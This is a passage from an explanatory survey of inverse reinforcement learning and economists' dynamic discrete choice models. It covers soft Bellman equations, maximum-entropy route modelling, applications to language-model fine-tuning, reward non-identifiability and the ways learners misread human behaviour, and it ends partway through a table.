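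Economists explain the noise by saying that people have reasons the observer can't see. An economist may know the price and duration of a commuter's journey by bus or car, but only the commuter knows that she has a heavy bag today. Her actual reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the part only she knows, and she always takes the action with the highest total. To the economist, her choices look random. If the ε(a) terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the Boltzmann formula gives her choice probabilities exactly.

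She also expects to have private reasons tomorrow, which affects how she values the future. With a discount factor γ, the equations are

V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Researchers call these the *soft Bellman equations*. An ordinary planner would set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a), but this formula gives a higher value whenever more than one action is available. With two equally good actions, the excess is σ ln 2, or about 0.69σ. The excess comes from the advantage of deciding on the day, when the commuter will know about her bag.

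Machine-learning researchers usually reach the same equations by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the person's reward. The bonus in each state is σ times the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average private reward in the economists' version. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also treats the two versions as one structural model. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies, but we can't tell from the recordings which account is right, because both predict the same choices.

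Rust's fitting algorithm, the nested fixed point, has the same structure as Vroman's loop. An outer search proposes parameters, and an inner search solves the soft Bellman equations for each proposal. The usual method for the inner search takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, which is around a billion per step for a thousand states and a trillion for ten thousand.

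In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid most of this work. Their method first estimates the person's action probabilities directly from the recordings, much as behaviour cloning does. It then computes, only once, which features each action leads to if the person keeps acting the same way. The weights then come from an ordinary softmax regression on these future features, with a correction for the private rewards. However, errors in the first estimate carry over to the weights. Aguirregabiria and Mira later reduced this problem by using the fitted model to improve the action probabilities and repeating the procedure. Rawat and Rust report a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop, allows neural-network reward functions and is up to a thousand times faster.

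Economists estimate a reward function because they want to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has recorded. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for a long time, so past data show little about what would happen if it stopped. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want from their choices under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut pollution. A policy copied from the same choices would not account for a change in the tax. The forecast still relies on the estimated preferences being right, which a good fit to past choices does not guarantee.

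### Likelihood against squared error

Likelihood is one way to measure how well a reward function explains the actions. *Policy matching*, which Neu and Szepesvári introduced in 2007, also plans with a candidate reward function, but minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded frequencies of each action. The measures differ most on rare actions. If a demonstrator takes an action one time in ten and the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, each occurrence adds 6.9 nats to the log loss, while the squared difference for that action is about 0.01.

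Ratia and colleagues compared the likelihood method on three tasks with policy matching and MWAL, which tries to match the demonstrator's expected feature totals. They credit the likelihood algorithm to Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009). All the demonstrators were programs.

The first environment was a grid with a narrow passage beside a pit. All three methods earned a reward above 0.95, compared with 0.996 for the demonstrator, and maximum likelihood did best with 0.987. In the second, where the agent had to follow paths across a larger grid, all three came close to the demonstrator.

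The third task was to sail a boat to a goal as quickly as possible while the wind changed at random. Six features described the boat's heading relative to the wind and the delay from changing tack. Each method learned from 5,120 demonstrations, and the table gives averages over ten runs with the most exact version of the gradient.

| Method | Total reward (demonstrator: −11.76) | States where the learner's best action matches the demonstrator's |
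|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | 90.9% |
| MWAL | −15,440 | 83.9% |

The gap in reward looks much larger than the gap in matching actions because one weight in the true reward function penalizes sailing straight into the wind by 100,000, while the other weights are between 1 and 4. If we ignore discounting, policy matching's result is equivalent to about one such mistake in every 60 voyages. Maximum likelihood avoided these mistakes with all three versions of the gradient, including a crude one that took 35 seconds instead of 332.

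Likelihood had a smaller lead in Vroman's own test. She compared seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid in which 30 per cent of moves went wrong at random. With enough demonstrations, likelihood and policy matching both did better than the rest. One of the weaker methods, based on causal entropy, was closely related to likelihood. But she ran it for 100 rounds and the others for 1,000, so its poor result may be weak evidence against the method.

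These tests suggest that likelihood is at least as good as squared error, and clearly better in one task. In both studies the demonstrator's true reward was a weighted sum of the features given to the learner, which nobody can arrange for a human demonstrator.

### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict drivers' routes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assigned probabilities to entire paths instead of single actions. Let f(path) be a list of feature totals, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The learner looks for a distribution over paths whose average totals match those of the recorded trips. Many distributions usually match, so the learner follows the *principle of maximum entropy* and chooses the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other would include preferences that the totals don't support.

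If actions have certain results, the answer is

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z,

where θ · f(path) is the total reward of the path and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The weights that solve this problem also maximise the likelihood of the recorded paths. The gradient of the log likelihood is the average feature totals in the recordings minus the average totals under the model. If the recorded trips contain 6 miles of motorway on average and the average under the model is 4, the learner raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops when the two averages are equal, which also gives a guarantee about performance if the true reward depends only on these features. The log loss is convex, as it was for the softmax policy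 with fixed features.

A city has too many possible paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination and compute, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths that start there. The probability of an action is the fraction of this sum that comes from paths beginning with that action. A second calculation works forwards from the start to find the expected number of times each road is used under the model.

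### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong when a model considers one action at a time. Three paths with the same reward lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first step and then separate, while path 3 is separate from the start.

If a model scores each action by the best reward it can lead to, both first steps score the same, so each gets a probability of 1/2. Paths 1 and 2 share a first step, and the second fork splits its probability equally between them. Path 3 therefore gets 1/2, and paths 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. The path model gives every path 1/3 because they all have the same reward. Researchers call the first model's uneven result *label bias*. It favours paths with few branches, and the same set of paths can have different probabilities on the return trip.

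Label bias can also make a worse path the most likely one. If path 3 is worth 0.5 less than the others and σ is 1, the action-by-action model gives it a probability of 38 per cent and the better paths 31 per cent each. The path model gives path 3 only 23 per cent and the others 38 per cent each.

It also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose drivers use the three paths equally often. Two-thirds of them then take the shared first step, and the action-by-action model can fit this only if path 3's reward is ln 2, or 0.69, lower than that of each of the other two.

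The soft Bellman equations remove the bias even though they also work one action at a time. If each path has reward R, the second fork has the value R + σ ln 2 because it has two equally good options. The shared first step is then twice as likely as the start of path 3, and each path has probability 1/3. The bias therefore comes from how the value of later choices is calculated. Ratia and colleagues use the value of the best later action, and Vroman uses an average weighted by probability, so both versions would give path 3 a probability of 1/2 and the other two paths 1/4 each.

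If paths 1 and 2 are two lanes of the same street, most people would think of them as one route, so the action-by-action numbers are probably closer to what they would do than an equal split.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles, and they matched it to a road network with over 300,000 segments. Each model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination.

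| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin method requires a reward function that makes the recorded route clearly better than any alternative, which is hard to find when drivers are inconsistent. Learning preferences from the trips gained about six percentage points over assuming that drivers take the fastest route. Only 1.5 of those points came from using the path model instead of the action-by-action model. The path model affected the probabilities more, giving a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. This difference matters more for a system that estimates how likely a driver is to use a particular street than for one that only suggests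 a route.

### Random transitions

The path formula becomes unreliable when actions have uncertain results. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the path's transitions. They presented this as an approximation for tasks where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The problem appears when a person chooses between a safe action that always earns 1 and a risky one that earns 2 or 0 with equal probability. Both are worth 1 on average, but the approximation compares e¹ ≈ 2.72 for the safe action with (e² + e⁰)/2 ≈ 4.19 for the risky one, and predicts that the person will gamble 61 per cent of the time. If the gamble pays 4 or −2 instead, the average is still 1 but the prediction rises to 91 per cent. The formula treats lucky results partly as if the person had chosen them. A learner fitted to people who choose both actions equally often would then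 have to infer that they dislike risk.

Ziebart and his co-authors extended the method to random transitions in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009). The version that became standard uses *causal entropy*, following *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). Causal entropy measures only how unpredictable the person's actions are, given what has happened before each one. It excludes the randomness of the task, because the person can't control it.

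The soft Bellman equations solve this problem too. They average the value over the possible next states before taking the exponential, so both gambles have a value of 1 and the model predicts an even split. If every action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, the equations give the same probabilities as the path formula.

### Larger models and language models

Route choice remains a major use of these ideas. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system from 2024 that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. They believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, and report that it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

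For language models, the question is whether a fitted reward function adds anything to supervised fine-tuning on the same example answers. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tested this. They treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as one choice and assume

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r_θ(x, y)),

where r_θ is the reward function and π_ref is a reference model, usually one that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with a built-in preference for answers the reference model would give. The gradient has the same form as for the taxi routes. Training raises the reward of the example answers and lowers the reward of answers that the current model writes.

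In practice, training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers under the current reward function. The second adjusts the reward function to score each example answer above the model's own answer to the same prompt. This step uses a loss for pairs of answers, so the procedure only approximates maximum likelihood.

In one experiment, a model with one billion parameters learned to summarise posts from 10,000 examples written by a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which its developers had trained on human preferences between summaries. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's 24 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 33 per cent after the additional training. The smaller model needed no new preference data, but it benefited indirectly from the preferences used to train the larger one.

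In another, a seven-billion-parameter model learned from a set of dialogues. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. Its average on six other tests rose from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent, though almost two-thirds of that gain came from one test, TruthfulQA. The learned reward function picked the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time overall, up from 56 per cent, but on questions about safety its accuracy fell from 62 to 49 per cent, about as good as guessing. This may be because the dialogues contained few good refusals.

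It isn't obvious why the extra step should help. If the reward function is flexible enough, the formula can produce any policy that the reference model doesn't rule out. The maximum-likelihood reward function then gives the same policy as maximum-likelihood supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues point to the older theory in which the errors of behaviour cloning grow with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues' later analysis weakens this argument, since supervised fine-tuning already minimises log loss. The gain may instead come from training on the model's own answers, or from a reward function that generalises better than the policy. Zeng and colleagues suggest both as reasons why reinforcement learning from human preferences outperforms supervised fine-tuning. Their experiments compare complete training procedures, so they can't show which of the two matters here.

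In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward function. If we treat a language model's next-token logits as action values, the model is Boltzmann-rational, and the soft Bellman equations give the reward for each token. They prove that, for text generation without discounting of future rewards, supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as one form of inverse reinforcement learning.

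The simplest such reward is the log probability of the token. At the fork, the rewards for left and right would again differ by 1.39. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, because it fits any behaviour perfectly and generally differs from the true reward. The proof shows that a reward function consistent with the example answers always exists, but it doesn't identify what their writers wanted.

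Such a reward can still be useful for further training. Log probabilities are never positive, so maximising their sum would favour short answers. Li and colleagues subtract from each token's log probability the log probability given by a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half gets a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 gets −0.69. In a worked answer about overtime pay, they changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Supervised fine-tuning provides no such signal about a model's own mistakes, because it trains only on the example answers.

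They then trained four models of four to eight billion parameters with this reward, using the same prompts as before. They report that this consistently improved on supervised fine-tuning across four instruction-following tests. Part of the reason may be that maximising a reward makes a model's outputs less varied. A walker who maximised the log-probability reward at the fork would always go left. This doesn't help when both routes are equally good, but it could help with text if good answers are common in the examples and each particular mistake is rare.

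Li and colleagues' guarantee that a higher learned reward means better answers depends on how accurate the learned reward is. The loss can be as large as twice the number of tokens times the largest error on any token. In a 500-token answer, an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a gain of up to 10 in the learned reward.

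## Do the actions single out one reward function?

Different reward functions can explain a person's actions equally well, so a learner that fits one of them has not necessarily found what the person wants. For almost any behaviour, there is a reward function that explains it, so we learn very little from the fact that one fits.

### A perfectly rational demonstrator

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the best action and the reward depends only on the state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are then possible. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so the best action is the one that leads to the most valuable states on average. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy π, P_a the matrix if the agent takes action a everywhere, and R the list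 of rewards. The values of the states under π are (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every action a.

In Santana's two-state task, an agent is either on firm ground (A) or on sand with food (B), and the demonstrated policy is to move when in A and stay when in B. Ng and Russell's condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfy it, as do 0 and 1,000, −50 and −49, and 0 and 0. A reward of zero in every state satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for any policy in any task, including a policy that avoids the food.

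Ng and Russell got around this by choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Their rule excludes the zero reward, but it only chooses between candidates that fit equally well, and nothing in the recordings supports it.

If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else can explain anyone's actions. Under this function, a driver who hits a wall counts as having wanted to hit it.

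### Potential shaping

*Potential shaping* turns one reward function into another that produces the same behaviour. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The potentials work like deposits. The agent pays one on entering a state and gets it back, with interest to make up for the discount, on leaving. Over a long run the payments cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

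The table applies this to the two-state task with γ = 0.9 and no fixed end, assuming that a move from B always leads back to A. The deposit reward uses potentials of 0 in A and 10 in B, and the walking reward uses −4.74 in A and −10 in B.

| Action | Food reward (original) | Deposit reward | Walking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A | 0 | −7.2 | 3.3 |
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
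| Move from B | 0 | 10 | −5.7 |

Under all three reward functions, moving from A is worth 0.77 more than staying there, and staying in B is worth 2.1 more than leaving, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. A perfectly rational agent therefore behaves the same way under all three, and so does a Boltzmann-rational agent with a given noise level. But the motives are very different: with the food reward, the agent wants to be where the food is, while with the walking reward, it gets nothing from being there but likes walking towards B and dislikes walking away.

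In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping a reward function never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal without further assumptions about the task.

### A noisy demonstrator

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a deterministic expert shows only which action is best, while the action probabilities of a noisy expert, who sometimes makes mistakes, also show how much better that action is than the others.

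Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown. They use the soft Bellman equations and write λ for the noise level. In that model, λ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), so the equations give the reward in terms of the policy, the transition probabilities and V. Enough recordings reveal the policy and the transitions, but they don't reveal V. The theorem is that any function v of the state will do in its place:

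r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

An agent with this reward function follows π exactly, and v is its value function.

The actions don't single out one reward function because there are more rewards to find than independent action probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which leaves one free number per state. The two-state task has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free. This is true even if the learner knows the policy perfectly, so more recordings can't help.

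Infinitely many reward functions explain any Markov policy that gives every action a positive probability. Finding one that fits a person's actions perfectly is therefore no evidence that the person was pursuing a goal, because some reward function would fit just as well if a commuter chose her route by rolling a die or a driver steered at a wall nine times out of ten.

The fit is informative only if researchers restrict the reward function in advance. A reward that depends only on the state has n values, one for each state. With three actions, a policy has 2n independent probabilities, so most policies won't fit any such reward, and a good fit is some evidence that a reward function explains the actions.

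*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that two reward functions lead to the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, and traces this result to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to tasks with continuous states and actions, where rewards can also differ on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. The more general result still leaves the reward function ambiguous.

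### When the ambiguity matters

Several reward functions can fit the same actions, but this often doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the noise model is correct, every reward function that fits the policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. A learner can pick any of these functions and use it to avoid the person's random mistakes. In the two-state task, maximising any of the three rewards leads to the food.

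A known change to the rewards is also harmless. If someone introduces a fine of 3 for leaving B, we can subtract 3 from the last row of every column, and the columns will still differ only by shaping.

The guarantee is weaker if the demonstrator is perfectly rational. The fitted reward function can identify the demonstrator's policy as the best, but it may rank the other policies wrongly except in very simple tasks.

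The two reward functions can lead to different actions when the environment changes. Suppose the ground becomes softer, so that an attempt to move from A succeeds 50 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. The agent should still move under the food reward, but it should now stay in A under the deposit reward. The charge of 7.2 for moving was correct when the agent had an 80 per cent chance of entering B and holding a deposit there, but at 50 per cent the correct charge would be 4.5. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 also makes the agent stay in A under the deposit reward.

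Skalse and Abate prove that no learner can rule out such failures from the recordings alone. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. After any change to the transition probabilities, however small, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well are at distance 1 from each other. The same is true of any change to the discount factor, unless the agent's actions do not affect where it goes.

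Tiny changes can matter this much because the rewards that cancel out can be as large as we like. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. An agent that gets −1,000 for reaching B and 4,000 for slipping back averages zero if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. At 79 per cent it averages 50 per attempt, far more than the food is worth. This is a worst case, and a learner built to favour small rewards would not produce such numbers, but that bias comes from the learner's designer rather than the demonstrations.

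This problem is familiar to economists. Cao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, a 1976 argument that rules describing people's past behaviour stop working when government policy changes, because people adapt.

### Narrowing the candidates

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state before looking at the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine all the other rewards. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the action with the fixed reward was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model.

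The lecture note calls this a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. However, the fixed rewards have to be correct to predict behaviour in a new environment. A researcher would infer the walking reward in the table after assuming that staying put is worth 0 in both states. That assumption hides the agent's interest in food, even though it sounds neutral.

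Another method is to observe the same preferences in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant if the tasks differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if one potential in the first task and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. In the two-state task, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 differ enough.

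This is difficult in practice because the person's reward must be the same in both tasks and the researcher must know the discount factors. Also, if the two tasks are very similar, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can provide similar information. If nothing after the deadline matters, the person's last choice depends only on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Comparing the last choice with earlier ones helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues show that this comparison can also determine a reward function up to a constant, provided that the function stays the same over time and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different states.

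Some machine-learning methods try to separate the reward from the potential automatically. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. According to the lecture note, the reward term is correct only if the true reward depends on the state alone, each action always has the same result in a given state, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. The two-state task fails the second condition because the agent sometimes slips.

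Researchers can also collect other kinds of feedback. For example, they could ask someone whether they would rather spend a minute in A or in B, regardless of what happens next. If the person chooses B, and we assume they answered accurately, we can reject the walking reward, which gives 0 for both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a framework for working out which ambiguities each source of data leaves and whether they matter for a given use.

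Recent work on games has a more modest goal than recovering the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that preserves how a player responds to the other player's strategy, even if the reward values are wrong. Observing a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find even this kind of reward function.

### When the person's planning ability is unknown

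All these methods assume that we know how a person's reward leads to their actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption.

One of their examples is a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has four tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he has the tens because he is betting confidently. The two rewards are opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

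Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. If planner p and reward R fit the person's behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and choose moves that achieve it.

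The proof assumes that the learner already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, so recording more actions or watching the person in more environments doesn't help. Without other information, the learner also can't choose a safe policy, because for any policy, some reward function makes the shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy. One combines the zero reward with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever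 the person does and assumes that the person looks only one step ahead. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair adds almost nothing to the program, so choosing the simplest pair also can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

They also argue that a sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it. The conjecture and the result both depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve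 the problem.

They propose adding *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these, but people must already share some, because they often agree about what others want. The Boltzmann-rational model includes the assumption that better actions are more likely, which rules out the opposite reward.

Researchers can also try to learn the planner from data. If they know what a person wants in some tasks, they can study the person's mistakes in those tasks and allow for similar mistakes in others. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tested learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann argue convincingly against inferring preferences from behaviour alone, but their result does not establish how strong the extra assumptions have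 to be.

A learner that only copies the person can ignore this problem, since every pair that fits predicts the same actions, but one that tries to do better than the person has to decide which actions were mistakes. At the fork, treating the person's habit of going left as a preference is harmless, because the routes are equally good. But if the left route were slightly slower, a learner that maximised the fitted reward function could still take it every time.

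## What goes wrong when people do not act as the Markov decision process assumes?

To infer what people want from what they do, a learner needs a model of how they turn wants into actions. People depart from such models in ways that random noise doesn't cover, and the learner may then mistake the departure for a preference. The café, pilot and late paper examples in this table come from a post by Steinhardt and Evans on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

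| Assumption | A person who breaks it | What a learner may infer |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded state contains everything the person used | She walks to a café without knowing that it has closed | She likes going for walks |
| The learner identifies the actions correctly | A pilot hits an attacker by reflex, and the learner counts this as a choice | He wanted to hit someone |
| The goal stays fixed | Someone clearing a table reaches for the red block, then decides to start with the green one | She gained something by reaching towards the red block |
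| The person plans well, apart from random noise | She puts off writing a paper until the last possible day | The paper doesn't matter to her |
| The learner knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities | A student cares more about the future than the learner assumes | She enjoys studying for its own sake |
| Reward adds up step by step | A walker wants to keep going in one direction, whichever it is | She doesn't mind which way she goes at any step |

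Behaviour cloning avoids some of these mistakes because it doesn't try to explain the actions. A policy cloned from the café customer also walks to a closed café, which correctly predicts what the customer would do. But the usual version still assumes that choices depend only on the recorded state and that the actions have been identified correctly.

### Information and actions

The café customer knew less than the learner assumed. People can also know more, as when a driver hears a siren that the camera doesn't record. Often several explanations fit the same action. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

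Forgetting is particularly hard to model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching the key presses of someone who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. The learner might infer that the person intends to keep resetting them. Modeling the person as having limited information doesn't easily fix this, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

A learner can also be wrong about which actions were available to the person. If a lift is out of order but the learner's model still includes it as an option, everyone who takes the stairs appears to prefer them.

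A computer can easily record a driver's actions by logging the steering wheel and the brake. Actions are much harder to recognise in a video of two co-pilots, where the film jumps forward in time and an action may be a nudge of the controls or a nod. Software that labels these actions must also classify a reflex as a choice or as something else. Philosophers and neuroscientists might settle which it is by studying what happens in the pilot's mind before he reacts, but the learner has no data on that.

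Steinhardt and Evans conclude that inverse reinforcement learning needs curated data, even though records of human behaviour are plentiful. Logs of what people do on a website contain both the state and the action, but they leave out people who rarely use computers and contain little about preferences over physical activities.

### A paper put off for nine days

Steinhardt and Evans modeled the late paper as a small Markov decision process. Alice has nine days to write it. Each day she can work, for a reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can't get the reward. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

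A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting only reduces the reward. The learner knows the cost of the work and has to infer R. Steinhardt and Evans gave it two different models of Alice:

- The optimal model assumes that she plans perfectly, apart from softmax noise of an unknown level.
- The discounting model allows for this too, but also for *hyperbolic discounting*, with an unknown strength.

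Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of the usual exponential weight γᵗ. The number k sets how impatient the person is.

The difference matters because hyperbolic discounting can make working tomorrow look better than working today, every day. Suppose the paper is worth 4 to Alice, the reward arrives two days after she does the work, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 ≈ 0.33, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and 0.33 is better than nothing, so she works. An exponential discounter would never behave like this, because a day's delay shrinks the values of the work and the reward by the same factor, so a paper worth writing tomorrow is worth more if she writes it today.

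In both cases, Steinhardt and Evans computed a probability distribution over R instead of a single best-fitting value. After six days of waiting, the optimal model assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the work. The discounting model never assigned a high probability to this.

When Alice finally did the work, the optimal model's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had been before the first day. Under that model, eight days of waiting followed by a day of work could be explained only as very noisy behaviour, which contains little information about what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

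This example shows that two reasonable models can lead to very different conclusions from the same record, and that a learner can be most confident in a conclusion just before further evidence overturns it. Because Alice is invented, the example can't show how often real people cause such errors.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's final action exposed the learner's mistake, but in another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples the mistake may go undetected. Someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of her actions correctly. A learner that models her goal could predict all of them, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal could push its accuracy below 99 per cent.

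The same can happen when the learner maximises likelihood. Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, which leaves 0.01 for what she does on day 100. Its log-likelihood is

99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −0.995 − 4.605 = −5.60.

To match this over 100 days, a model with the right goal must give her actions a geometric mean probability of at least exp(−0.056) ≈ 0.946. If the mean is only 0.94, the model scores −6.19 and loses the comparison, even though its goal is right.

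More data of the same kind makes this worse. The likelihood favours the enjoyment model by a factor of 1.8 for one person, and by a factor of about 355 for ten people with the same record. A longer plan also raises the average probability that the right model needs. With 999 boring days and a daily probability of 0.999, that average is about 0.992.

The recorded actions may also end before the person reaches her goal. Someone might go online most days to read course notes. A website would log the reading, but it is less likely to have a record of her taking the exam, passing the course and getting an internship as a result. Without those later records, no action in the data is evidence against the theory that she just likes reading course notes.

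Many datasets contain short snapshots of many people instead of long records of a few. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points, two per cent of voters may have switched to her, or six per cent may have switched to her and four per cent away. Similarly, two people who act differently may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan.

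The enjoyment model fails when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring work, but someone who wanted the goal would take the shortcut.

One objection is that real records contain much more detail. A student preparing for an exam reads different pages from one reading for pleasure, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn that such expectations have failed before. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated text essentially as a sequence. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100, and concentrating on those, but this requires someone to know which predictions they are.

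### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong each of the three standard models of a person can be before it becomes useless, assuming unlimited recordings of the person's actions. They tested whether the fitted reward function has the same best policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

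| Model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
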